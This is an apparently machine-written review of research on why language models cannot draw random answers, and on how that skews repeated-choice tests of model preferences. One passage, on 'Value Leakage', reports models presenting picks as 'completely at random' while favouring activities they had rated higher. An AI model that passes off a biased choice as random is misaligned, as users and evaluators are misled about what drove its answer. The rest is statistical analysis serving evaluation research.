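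Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 target distributions. These included an even spread between 0 and 1, the normal distribution, and a weighted coin that should give 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. For each target, they made 1,000 separate requests for one number and tested whether the results could have come from that distribution. Ten models failed all 15 tests, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout passed only the one for the weighted coin.

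With 1,000 draws, these tests are strict enough to fail a 70–30 coin if 66% of its draws are 1, an error few experimenters would worry about. The models' errors on this coin were much larger. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, missed the target share by 29 to 32 percentage points, about what we would see if they had answered 1 every time. Changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 made no difference for Gemma 3. It helped GPT-4o only at 1.2, where the error fell from 31 to 21 points.

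Ansari notes that the habits found for integers might not extend to other kinds of options, but two further experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that some skew does. In one, they asked six models for 1,000 separate image descriptions of a person in a coat, with the colour drawn evenly from seven. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. In the other, they asked for medical exam questions with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D. These experiments are weaker evidence about randomness alone, because the model also has to write a description or a question. But they are closer to a preference test, where the options are also described in words and labelled with letters.

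### Many draws in one reply

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also asked their models to flip 20 coins in a single reply. Over 94% of the sequences began with heads. The models switched between heads and tails too often. Eight fair flips contain 3.5 switches on average, but most models averaged around five, even at high temperatures. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads.

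Most of the models produced hardly any runs of three heads, although a fair coin produces a run of at least four identical flips in about three out of four sequences of 20. People make similar but milder mistakes. They switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, avoid long runs, and produce numbers of heads and tails that are too close to equal.

To compare how predictable the sequences were, Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a statistical model that used seven flips to predict the eighth. The best prediction for a fair coin has an average squared error of 0.25, and the error for human sequences is slightly above 0.24. Most of the language models had clearly lower errors, especially at low temperatures. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with errors close to the human figure at high temperatures. But this result excludes replies with no usable sequence, which Van Koevering and Kleinberg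 discarded before asking again. At most settings, these made up well over half of GPT-3.5's replies.

A model that switches between heads and tails too often can produce totals that look fair. Van Koevering and Kleinberg estimated the probability that GPT-4 would give heads after various earlier flips. With no earlier flip it was practically 100%, after one heads it was 0.1%, and after one tails it was 99.6%. A model that continued in this way would alternate between heads and tails, so 20 flips would contain exactly ten heads and a count of heads would show no bias. But if the same model were asked for one flip in each of 20 separate conversations, it would give 20 heads.

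The switching need not be this rigid to produce a nearly even total. Suppose a model always starts with heads and changes sides with probability s at each later flip. If the chance of heads on one flip differs from 50% by d, it differs by d × (1 − 2s) on the next. Some of the smaller Llama models changed sides about 65% of the time, and s = 0.65 gives a multiplier of −0.3. The chance of heads is then 100% on the first flip, 35% on the second and 54.5% on the third, and soon settles near 50%. Over 20 flips, heads comes up about 52% of the time on average. This total is nearly even because of the switching, so it does not show how skewed the first flip is, and the first flip is the only one that a separate request would produce.

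Zhao and colleagues found the same gap. Besides making 1,000 separate requests, they asked each model for 1,000 numbers in a single reply. GPT-4o did best in the single reply, passing six of the 15 tests and matching the target share of 1s on the weighted coin almost exactly. In separate requests, it missed that target by 31 percentage points and passed none of the tests. Even within one reply, the median model passed only one of the 15 tests, and the fit got worse when the researchers asked two of the models for more than 1,000 numbers. The tests also check only how often each value occurs, not the order of the numbers.

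Some repeated-choice tests ask a question several times in one conversation. If a model's tendency to switch answers extends to questions about jobs, its answers on these tests could look like those of a person who randomizes deliberately. Asking each time in a separate conversation removes this effect, but the answers then show the skew of the model's single draws.

### Favourites that change with the request

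The bias is not stable, so an experimenter can't measure it once and correct for it, as they could if a model gave heads 85% of the time whatever the question.

The skew also depends on the language of the prompt. At temperature 2 on the range 1–10, Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every call in English, in 80% of calls in Russian and in 34% in Japanese. In Japanese, its favourite between 1 and 5 was 1, which the other models almost never gave. More recent models also vary by language when they flip coins. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 54 to 46 split for GPT-5.1 in Chinese but a strong skew in French and Spanish. When asked to pick an integer between −10 and 10, Kimi-k2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was nearly even in English but scored zero for randomness in Chinese. A fair-looking result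 in one language is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

The format of the answer and the description of the task also affect how often models switch between the two outcomes. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for coin flips separated by spaces, it switched 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. When they asked for the same letters without spaces, it switched 38% of the time. GPT-4 also switched less without spaces, but still more than a fair coin would. Of the eight task descriptions they tried, assigning 20 patients at random to treatment or control produced the most switching, 80% in Llama 3.1.

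The order in which a prompt mentions heads and tails can change how often a model's sequences start with heads, and the direction of the change differs between models. At temperature 1.5, the share of Qwen's sequences that began with heads rose from 47% when the prompt mentioned heads first to 91% when it mentioned tails first, while GPT-3.5's share fell from 76% to 50%. Most people start with heads in either case, but their share also falls, from 87% to 67%. Many of the models' replies at this temperature were unusable, so their exact percentages are unreliable.

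Telling a model not to pick its favourite number does not produce an even spread either. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42 from the range 1–100, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. A model's bias on a plain coin flip therefore doesn't tell an experimenter how far to correct its answers when heads stands for a law firm and tails for an orchestra. The correction would have to be measured with the same language, wording and answer format as the test, and once the options are attached, a preference could be part of any skew that remains.

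## Why can a model describe a distribution but not draw from it?

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model might give heads in 85% of its coin flips because it doesn't understand what a fair coin is. They stated the odds in the prompt. GPT-4o could write the odds down almost perfectly, but when it had to draw one outcome with those odds, it gave nearly the same answer every time. They attribute much of this gap between describing the odds and drawing from them to post-training. Other groups have found supporting evidence, although base models also follow stated odds poorly.

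### Drawing from stated odds

In the main experiments, Jang and colleagues sent each prompt to GPT-4o 200 times in separate calls, at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. Each prompt stated a probability for every outcome and asked for a single draw.

| Target | Stated probabilities (%) | GPT-4o's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 70, 30 | 100, 0 |
| The number 5 or 4 | 70, 30 | 100, 0 |
| Three options | 50, 30, 20 | 98, 2, 1 |
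| 1 or 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Five options | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GPT-4o matched only one other target, "always output 5". When the target was an even spread from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94% of calls.

GPT-4o did respond to the stated odds. In the fourth row it never gave 2, 3 or 4, so it followed the part of the instruction that a single answer can satisfy. When Jang and colleagues swapped the odds in the first row so that B had the 70%, all 200 answers changed from A to B. They conclude that GPT-4o uses the odds to identify one answer.

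Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. If a model draws correctly, the share of 1s rises in a straight line with p. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced something close to a step instead. At p = 45% it answered 1 in only 2% of calls, and just above 50% it answered 1 nearly every time. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, did not remove the step. Seven other models showed the same pattern.

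When the odds are exactly 50%, neither answer is more likely, so the model's bias toward certain words determines its choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the odds of the first-mentioned word to 49%, that one-point change overrode any bias, and the model never chose that word in any of the 11 pairs they tried.

A request for a random number is a tie of this kind, which may be why models favour particular answers so strongly there. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an even draw, it answered 42 in 78% of calls on the range 1–100 and 7 in 97% of calls on the range 1–10. It gave G in 47% of draws from the alphabet. Its numbers between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, and none fell below 0.27 or above 0.76. When the prompt forbade 7, 71% of the answers were 3, and when it forbade 42, about half were 37. Only the letters spread out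 much, with K the most common at 16% once G was forbidden.

Some models do not follow the step. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the 70% answer in 77% of calls, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a different failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it assigned heads a probability of 67.8%, favouring the less likely side.

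### Describing the same odds

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both drawing from and describing five target distributions, with ten instructions for each target. The targets were an even spread over five numbers, a fair coin, a 70–30 coin and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight of the instructions asked for one draw per call, some with added help such as a report of GPT-4o's own skewed record, twenty example draws or a reasoning procedure. The mean total variation distance from the targets was between 0.43 and 0.52 with these instructions. The other two asked for a description in a single call, either as a list of 20 outcomes in the right proportions or as a probability for each option, and the mean distance was 0.03.

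A model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 1 minus that answer's stated probability. If it always gave the likeliest answer, its distance would be 0.30 for the 70–30 coin, 0.50 for the fair coin, and 0.54 on average over the five targets. GPT-4o's 0.52 on a plain request is therefore close to what a model with no randomness would get. The 0.03 it got by writing down probabilities is about as small as the test allows. Jang and colleagues used an ordinary random number generator to make 200 draws from those probabilities, and even 200 flips of a fair coin miss an even split by about 0.03 on average.

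Describing these targets is an easy test, because the prompt already contains the odds and the model can copy them. Opinion surveys are a harder one. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different respondents, with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. When they instead asked GPT-4o once for the distribution of the population's answers, without simulating respondents, the result was 0.22 away. That is still a large error, and GPT-4o may have seen some of Pew's published results in training. But even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described least accurately, the pooled answers were further off than the descriptions, at 0.49 against 0.34, so missing knowledge does not explain why they were worse.

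GPT-4o succeeds when a request has one correct reply, such as a list of 14 As and 6 Bs, because it can give that reply every time. To draw correctly, it would have to reply differently from call to call. When Jang and colleagues asked for ten lists of 20 outcomes per target, the items came in nearly the same order each time, so a list is not a set of 20 draws. When they asked for a list of only one item, the distance went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60.

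Smaller models can also fail to describe a distribution. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly named the type and parameters of a distribution for at least 90% of targets in five of six families. But when asked to list the probabilities of individual outcomes for less familiar distributions, such as the highest of several dice, its median error was 0.71, no better than for its draws. Unlike a 70–30 split, those probabilities take some calculation. The contrast between describing and drawing is therefore clearest when the description is simple or the model is capable.

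### Why a higher temperature does not help

By the softmax formula, the odds of A against B are

p(A) / p(B) = e^(g/T),

where g is A's logit minus B's and T is the temperature. A 70–30 split has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. At temperature 1, this requires a gap of g = ln(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.85.

Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the logits for A and B using the log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns for the most likely tokens, since the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For the 70–30 target, the gap was 14.75. At temperature 1, B would appear about once in 2.5 million calls, which is consistent with the 200 As out of 200. A 70–30 split requires the gap divided by the temperature to equal 0.85, which means a temperature of about 17. The interface allows at most 2, where the odds still favor A by about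 1,600 to 1.

A led B by 6.5 when the prompt stated no odds, and telling the model to give B 30% of the time more than doubled that lead.

The gaps for the other targets are no easier to fix. For the five-option target in the table, the gap between the top two answers was more than 16 but should have been ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Reducing it that much would take a temperature of about 56. An even split requires a gap of exactly zero, so no temperature can fix the gap of 9.2 that Jang and colleagues measured between 1 and 5 in the fourth row.

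These temperatures would work less well than the calculation suggests, because it counts only the listed answers. At a temperature of 17, every other token would also become far more likely, and many replies would contain neither A nor B. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models at temperatures up to 10. The draws still failed statistical tests, and many replies no longer had the requested format. Arabi and colleagues used the right answer to pick the best temperature for each target, and this removed only 19% of the error.

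The sampler doesn't cause much of the concentration either. Ansari calculated that a top-p cut-off of 95% adds a median of only 0.035 to a model's distance from uniform on the range 1–30. The rest was already in the probabilities the model assigned.

### Does reasoning help?

Models can calculate the right probabilities and still not follow them. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which an RNA fragment matches two genes equally well. Earlier, 1,000 fragments had matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and the prompt asked for final results that mirror the true levels of both genes. The right policy is to assign ambiguous fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out in their reasoning, then almost never answered A. When Yang and Zhang changed the fragment counts, the answers followed the same step pattern as before, switching to A once its share passed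 50%.

The models also played a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match. The payoffs are uneven, so the best strategy is to mix the two sides with particular odds. The models could again derive those odds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered in steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave irregular results that were neither steps nor correct. When the same kind of game involved a startup and a dominant competitor, the models mostly tried to outguess the opponent instead of looking for the right odds.

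To find where the reasoning fails, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standard recipe: pick a random number u between 0 and 1, answer A if u is below 0.7, and otherwise answer B. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls for the 70–30 target, but its values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. The recipe needs a random number, and the model was no better at producing one than at choosing randomly between A and B. On two of the five-option targets, it also applied the rule badly, giving the answer that matched its u in only 38% and 20% of calls.

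Gu and colleagues found that even fairly small models can turn a random number into a draw from a distribution. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more did this correctly when given a random number in the prompt and asked for an even draw from ten digits. Reasoning seems to add some variety, since Qwen3 with reasoning switched off answered 42 every time when picking from 1–100.

### How post-training narrows the answers

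Most developers of commercial models do not release their base models, so the evidence on causes comes mainly from smaller open models. Jang and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions on the same five targets. The table shows the mean total variation distance for single draws.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
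| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The post-trained Qwen model scored 0.54, the same score as a model that always gives the most likely answer. Post-training did not make every draw worse. The post-trained Llama was off by only 0.02 on the 70–30 coin, but by 0.41 on the fair coin.

Mistral's developers say its post-training used example answers and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that kind of reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. In OLMo-2's public checkpoints, the error grew at each stage of post-training. The distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on comparisons between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures do not show what any stage would do alone.

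Any further training might have had the same effect, so Jang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained on trillions more tokens, without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

In their last test, they subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's to get the update made by post-training, then added varying amounts of that update back to the base model. Qwen2.5's distance was 0.198 with none of the update, 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125%, which goes beyond what the developers released. The distance for OLMo-2's first stage also rose, from 0.236 with none of the update to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125%.

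In the main comparison, the base models saw worked examples in the prompt, while the post-trained models saw an ordinary chat message. The weight test removed this difference by using the same prompt for every version. The full gap for Qwen2.5 was then 0.26, compared with 0.34 in the main comparison, so the difference in prompts may account for about a quarter of the original gap.

These results extend *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), which compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. West and Potts collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each model. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from even, was roughly ten times as high for the post-trained models, or higher. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. It was also the base models' most common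 answer, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, among both base and post-trained models.

West and Potts also tested games in which the model isn't asked to answer randomly but loses if it is predictable. In one, the model chose among seven hiding spots, and an opponent who knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who is equally likely to choose any spot wins about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 76% of its games, and Meta's post-trained version of it won 31%.

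Gu and colleagues found the same pattern directly in the models' probabilities. They switched off reasoning and asked the models for a digit from 0 to 9. Post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B put 66% and 69% of their probability on a single digit, while the base versions gave no digit more than 14%.

One likely reason is that post-training usually scores one reply at a time. If one reply to a prompt scores higher than the others, the model scores best by always giving it. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) show in *MaD-RL* that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, concentrates a model's outputs on a single option. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

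Arabi and colleagues kept this method but changed each reply's score to twice the difference between its answer's target probability and that answer's share of the other replies in its group. A reply therefore scores higher when its answer is too rare among the others. Suppose 63 of 64 replies are heads and the target is 70% heads. Each heads reply scores 2 × (0.7 − 62/63), or about −0.57, and the single tails reply scores 2 × (0.3 − 0), or 0.6. The training then makes tails much more likely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this removed 79% of the error on most of the targets used in training and 36% on types of distribution the model had not seen, while scores on tests of general ability barely changed. Training the model directly on the correct probabilities fitted the training targets better, but lowered its score by 10 points on a test of general knowledge and by 23 on a test of following instructions.

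These results show that a language model can learn to draw more accurately from stated odds, but this training might not work on a more certain model. If all 64 replies are heads, they all get the same score, so none is above the group's average and training reinforces nothing. Given the gap Jang and colleagues measured for the 70–30 target, GPT-4o would almost never produce the B that the method needs.

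### What post-training does not explain

Base models give more varied answers than post-trained ones, but they follow stated odds poorly. All three base models in Jang and colleagues' main comparison missed both of the uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. Over all five targets, their average miss was 0.19 to 0.20, while a model that ignored the stated odds and gave every option an equal chance would average 0.18. The base models did better than such a model on the 70–30 coin, so they made some use of the odds, but much of their advantage over post-trained models comes from their answers being more spread out. Post-training seems mostly to remove that spread.

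*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models draw from stated distributions, reports similar results. In three pairs of models, the post-trained versions passed a test of fit to the target slightly more often than the base versions. But the post-trained versions usually gave less varied answers, and the base versions sometimes gave values that the target did not allow. Whether post-training makes draws worse therefore depends partly on the targets and on how researchers measure the error.

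It is also unclear which part of post-training matters most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces several versions of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo-2, and reports that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. Jang and colleagues also cannot explain why some surface changes to a prompt restore part of the lost variety. In the survey experiment, they varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description from call to call. This reduced the distance between the model's answers and the real ones from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

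GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models fail in less uniform ways. On the range 1–100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. It gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, where even draws would give about 87. Its coin flips were still about 20 points from even, but those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash were only about 5 points off. On the five targets, though, the five other models that Jang and colleagues tested missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, but all of them could still produce an accurate list of 20 outcomes.

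Some recent models still have difficulty choosing evenly among four labelled options. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, each model chose one of the servers only about 0.1% of the time.

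## What goes wrong when a model's own draws are read as evidence about its preferences?

If the four servers in that last experiment had been four job offers, an analyst would probably have concluded that both Gemini models disliked one of the jobs, since each picked it about once in a thousand calls. But the prompt called for an even choice, so that conclusion would have been wrong.

Two randomization tests are prone to this mistake because the model itself does the randomizing. One is the repeated-choice test, and the other adds an instruction to the question, such as "if you cannot decide, pick at random". In both, the experimenter counts the model's answers.

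Both tests assume that an agent that cannot decide between two options will vary its answers, choosing each about half the time, and that an agent that has decided will give the same answer every time. If so, an even split means that the agent has no preference, and a lopsided count means that it has one. Every step of this argument can fail for language models.

### Undecided models that never vary

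Neither indifference nor incomparability implies varied answers. A person who can't rank two job offers may always take the one that arrived first.

A language model at temperature zero similarly returns the same answer to a fixed prompt, even if the second-best answer was almost as likely. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models compare pairs of answer options from exam questions at this setting, with each pair shown in both orders. The choice depended on which option came first in 17% of pairs for the most consistent model and 33% for GPT-4o. Choosing by coin flip would give inconsistent answers in half of the pairs. Repeating each question 20 times in a single order would have shown perfect consistency, even on the pairs where position decided the answer. Most exam questions have one right answer, though,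 so we can infer little from these percentages about how often order affects choices on matters of taste.

Recent models can be just as rigid when no answer to a question is better than another. *Bongard* (2026) reports asking eight chat models 18 such questions, including coin flips, die rolls and tie-breaks, 40 times each. Four models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) never said tails. Seven of the eight rolled a 7 on a ten-sided die at least 95% of the time.

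### Twenty questions to an undecided model

Even when an undecided model varies its answers, they may not split evenly. Suppose a model has no preference between options A and B. In the prompt, heads stands for A and tails for B, and the model says heads 85% of the time, as GPT-4o does on plain coin flips. Over 20 fresh conversations, it gives about 17 answers for A. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 20 flips only about once in 800 tries, so the analyst reports a strict preference for A.

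With 20 questions, an analyst using the usual 5% standard would report a preference if at least 15 answers were for the same option. This model gives at least 15 answers for A in 93% of such experiments. A larger sample would not help, because the share of A answers would stay near 85% instead of approaching 50%. With 200 questions, the analyst would mistakenly report a preference almost every time.

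Now let heads stand for B. The model still says heads 85% of the time, so about 17 of the 20 answers are for B, and the analyst reports the opposite preference with the same confidence. If the analyst pools the two experiments, A gets about 20 of the 40 answers. This correctly suggests that the model has no preference, although the answers were not evenly split in either arrangement. The pooled count may also be more regular than chance would produce. Forty fair flips give exactly 20 heads only about one time in eight, but a model that always said heads would give A exactly 20 of the 40 answers every time. The same effect appears in real data. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) traces several models' pooled shares of one half in a two-player game to the order in which the prompt listed the moves.

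Counterbalancing therefore protects an analyst from reporting a preference that doesn't exist, but it can also hide a real one. Suppose that without any bias towards heads, the model would choose A 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Its bias towards heads has odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. If the two influences add up in the logits, their odds multiply. When heads stands for A, the odds of A are 13.2 to 1, or 93%. When heads stands for B, they are 2.33/5.67, or 0.41 to 1, which is 29%. The average is 61%. The table shows the same calculation for three strengths of the bias.

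| Share of heads without a preference | A's share when heads is A | A's share when heads is B | Pooled share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 93% | 29% | 61% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 51% |

The preference is equally strong in all three rows, but in the last one the pooled result is almost indistinguishable from a tie. In principle, the analyst could recover the 70% by averaging log odds instead of percentages, but in the last row that means distinguishing 2.3% from the 1% that the bias alone would produce, which takes hundreds of calls. With 20 calls per arrangement, the analyst would see only heads more often than not.

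An even split is also a poor standard for an undecided agent. An indifferent agent has no reason to mix at even odds, since all odds are equally good to it, and neither does an agent that can't compare the options. The students who entered numbers from 0 to 10 on Agranov and Ortoleva's price lists often mixed at uneven odds.

### "If you cannot decide, pick at random"

Telling a model to randomize when it is undecided gives it a reason to vary its answers, but a lopsided count still doesn't show a preference, because the model makes the draw itself. If it tends to pick A when choosing at random, it will tend to give A whether it prefers A or is undecided and following the instruction.

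Telling a model to "pick at random" may also make its answers less varied. When Jang and colleagues stated odds for five options, GPT-4o went from a tie between its two leading answers to an almost certain choice of one. The instruction to pick at random states no odds, so it may have a weaker effect. Still, an experimenter can't assume that adding a sentence about chance to the prompt leaves the model's other tendencies unchanged.

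Third, a pick that a model calls random can follow its preferences. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to settle a debate by picking one of two activities "completely at random", without considering any preferences. The researchers ran 10,000 such pairings and compared each activity's average rating with how often the model picked it. For GPT-5.5 without tools, the correlation was 0.82. Most other models also favoured activities they had rated higher, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

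A correlation of 0.82 means that picks followed ratings closely across the activities, but it doesn't measure how large the effect was. A model could pick its best-rated activities 55% of the time and its worst-rated ones 45% of the time and still produce a high correlation. A model might also have picked what it expected the friends to enjoy rather than what it preferred itself. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user and found that the models' own preference ratings usually predicted the picks better. But the two sets of ratings were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were picking for the friends.

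The skew in these picks carried information about the ratings. But GPT-5.5 mostly presented its picks as random, so an experimenter couldn't tell from its counts or its explanations whether it had been undecided. Counterbalancing doesn't help either, because the bias is tied to the activity, whatever its position or label.

If the model picks the law firm in 17 of 20 answers after this instruction, there are therefore at least three possible explanations. The model may prefer the firm and have ignored the instruction. It may have been undecided and defaulted to one answer. Or it may have tried to pick at random but leaned towards the job it rates higher.

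### Decisiveness as a measure of completeness

Published research on model preferences uses a version of the same inference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments, they asked about each pair ten times in each order at temperature 1, which gave 20 answers per pair.

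They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility that varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means have a probability of 50%. The further apart the means are relative to the noise, the closer the probability gets to 0 or 100%.

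Mazeika and colleagues used the average confidence of a model's choices as a rough measure of completeness. Confidence is high when the model keeps choosing the same outcome whichever order the options are presented in. Larger models were more confident, which the researchers interpret as "a form of emerging completeness". They add that confidence alone cannot show whether the preferences are coherent or just random arrangements.

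The measure doesn't fit the usual definition of completeness, which the paper also uses. An agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence. An agent that could not compare most of the outcomes, but always chose the one with the shorter description, would have incomplete preferences and very high confidence. The forced choice gives the first agent no way to report indifference and the second no way to report that it can't compare the outcomes. *Mind the Gap* found that many models give neutral answers to such questions when the prompt allows them.

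The measure is even harder to interpret when an undecided model gives the same answer every time instead of choosing at random, and the effect depends on whether the model favours a label or an outcome. If it always answers "A", its choices in the two orders cancel out, so the confidence for that pair is as low as it can be and the fitted utilities come out about equal. But if it always chooses the same outcome whatever the label, as Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly did when it picked "sun" over "moon" in 98% of calls at even odds, both orders agree and the pair counts as a confident preference. Answers could therefore become more decisive with scale because larger models break ties more consistently, even if they can rank no more pairs than smaller ones. West and Potts's finding that larger models were worse at random choices than smaller ones makes this explanation more plausible, though they compared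 only two sizes.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the choices form a ranking. If a model chose arbitrarily between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which it chose x over y, y over z and z over x. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. So arbitrary tie-breaking can't explain most of the choices, though it could still explain those between outcomes of similar value. Tie-breaking would also leave no cycles if the model followed a consistent rule, such as taking the more familiar outcome.

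The paper's robustness checks have a similar limit. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. But the outcomes were as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so most of the ranking would stay the same under almost any rewording. High correlations over the whole list are therefore weak evidence about near-ties, which is where an analyst would look for indifference or incomparability.

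### Three thousand dollars or a car

Mazeika and colleagues discuss near-ties in an appendix, where they defend reading "always A" as indifference. On the pairs where GPT-4o was least confident, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They also compared utility models fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. Across many language models, the averaged version predicted held-out choices better, which suggests that language models default to a favored label when two outcomes have similar value.

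In their example, GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answered "A" in both orders. When offered $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when offered $1,000, it took the car. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers depend on value and that the label matters only when the options are close, but it is weaker evidence of indifference. An agent that prefers more money to less can be indifferent between the car and only one exact amount. If that amount is $3,000, GPT-4o should take the money at $3,100 and the car at $2,900.

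The example includes no amounts that close. The researchers raised the $3,000 to $10,000, which would probably lead both an indifferent agent and one that could not quite compare the two options to choose the money. Suppose GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500. It couldn't be indifferent at all three amounts. Either the car and the money would be incomparable over that range, or GPT-4o would have a preference too weak to overcome its bias towards "A", as in the last row of the table above. Both cases produce a pooled result of 50%, as does exact indifference. The fitted formula can represent 50% only as equal means, so it records all three cases as a tie.

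The opposite error arises when a model's draws always land on the same outcome. Suppose a model can't compare the law firm with the orchestra but always answers "the firm". Raising the orchestra's salary by $500 wouldn't change the answer, and neither would raising the firm's. An agent that strongly preferred the law firm would behave the same way, so sweetening can't reveal that the model finds the two jobs incomparable.

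Some economists would reply that if a model always takes the firm, even against a slightly better orchestra, that is all it means to have a preference. Cailloux and Destercke's definition gives a reason to ask for more, because it requires a preference to survive irrelevant changes in the situation. If the answer flips when the experimenter rewords the question or writes it in French, it isn't a preference in their sense. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal whether the answer would flip.

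### Several rankings in one model

A language model may follow a clear ranking each time it answers a question and still give different answers, if the ranking itself changes between calls. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue that this happens often.

Seven open-weight models compared every possible pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. They had to say which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders, under four versions of the instructions and with random letters as labels.

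The researchers first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If it could, and the noise affected every item equally, choice shares would obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The models broke the rule more often and by larger margins than noise would produce. The result held when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, so it doesn't come from pooling different prompts. In the clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

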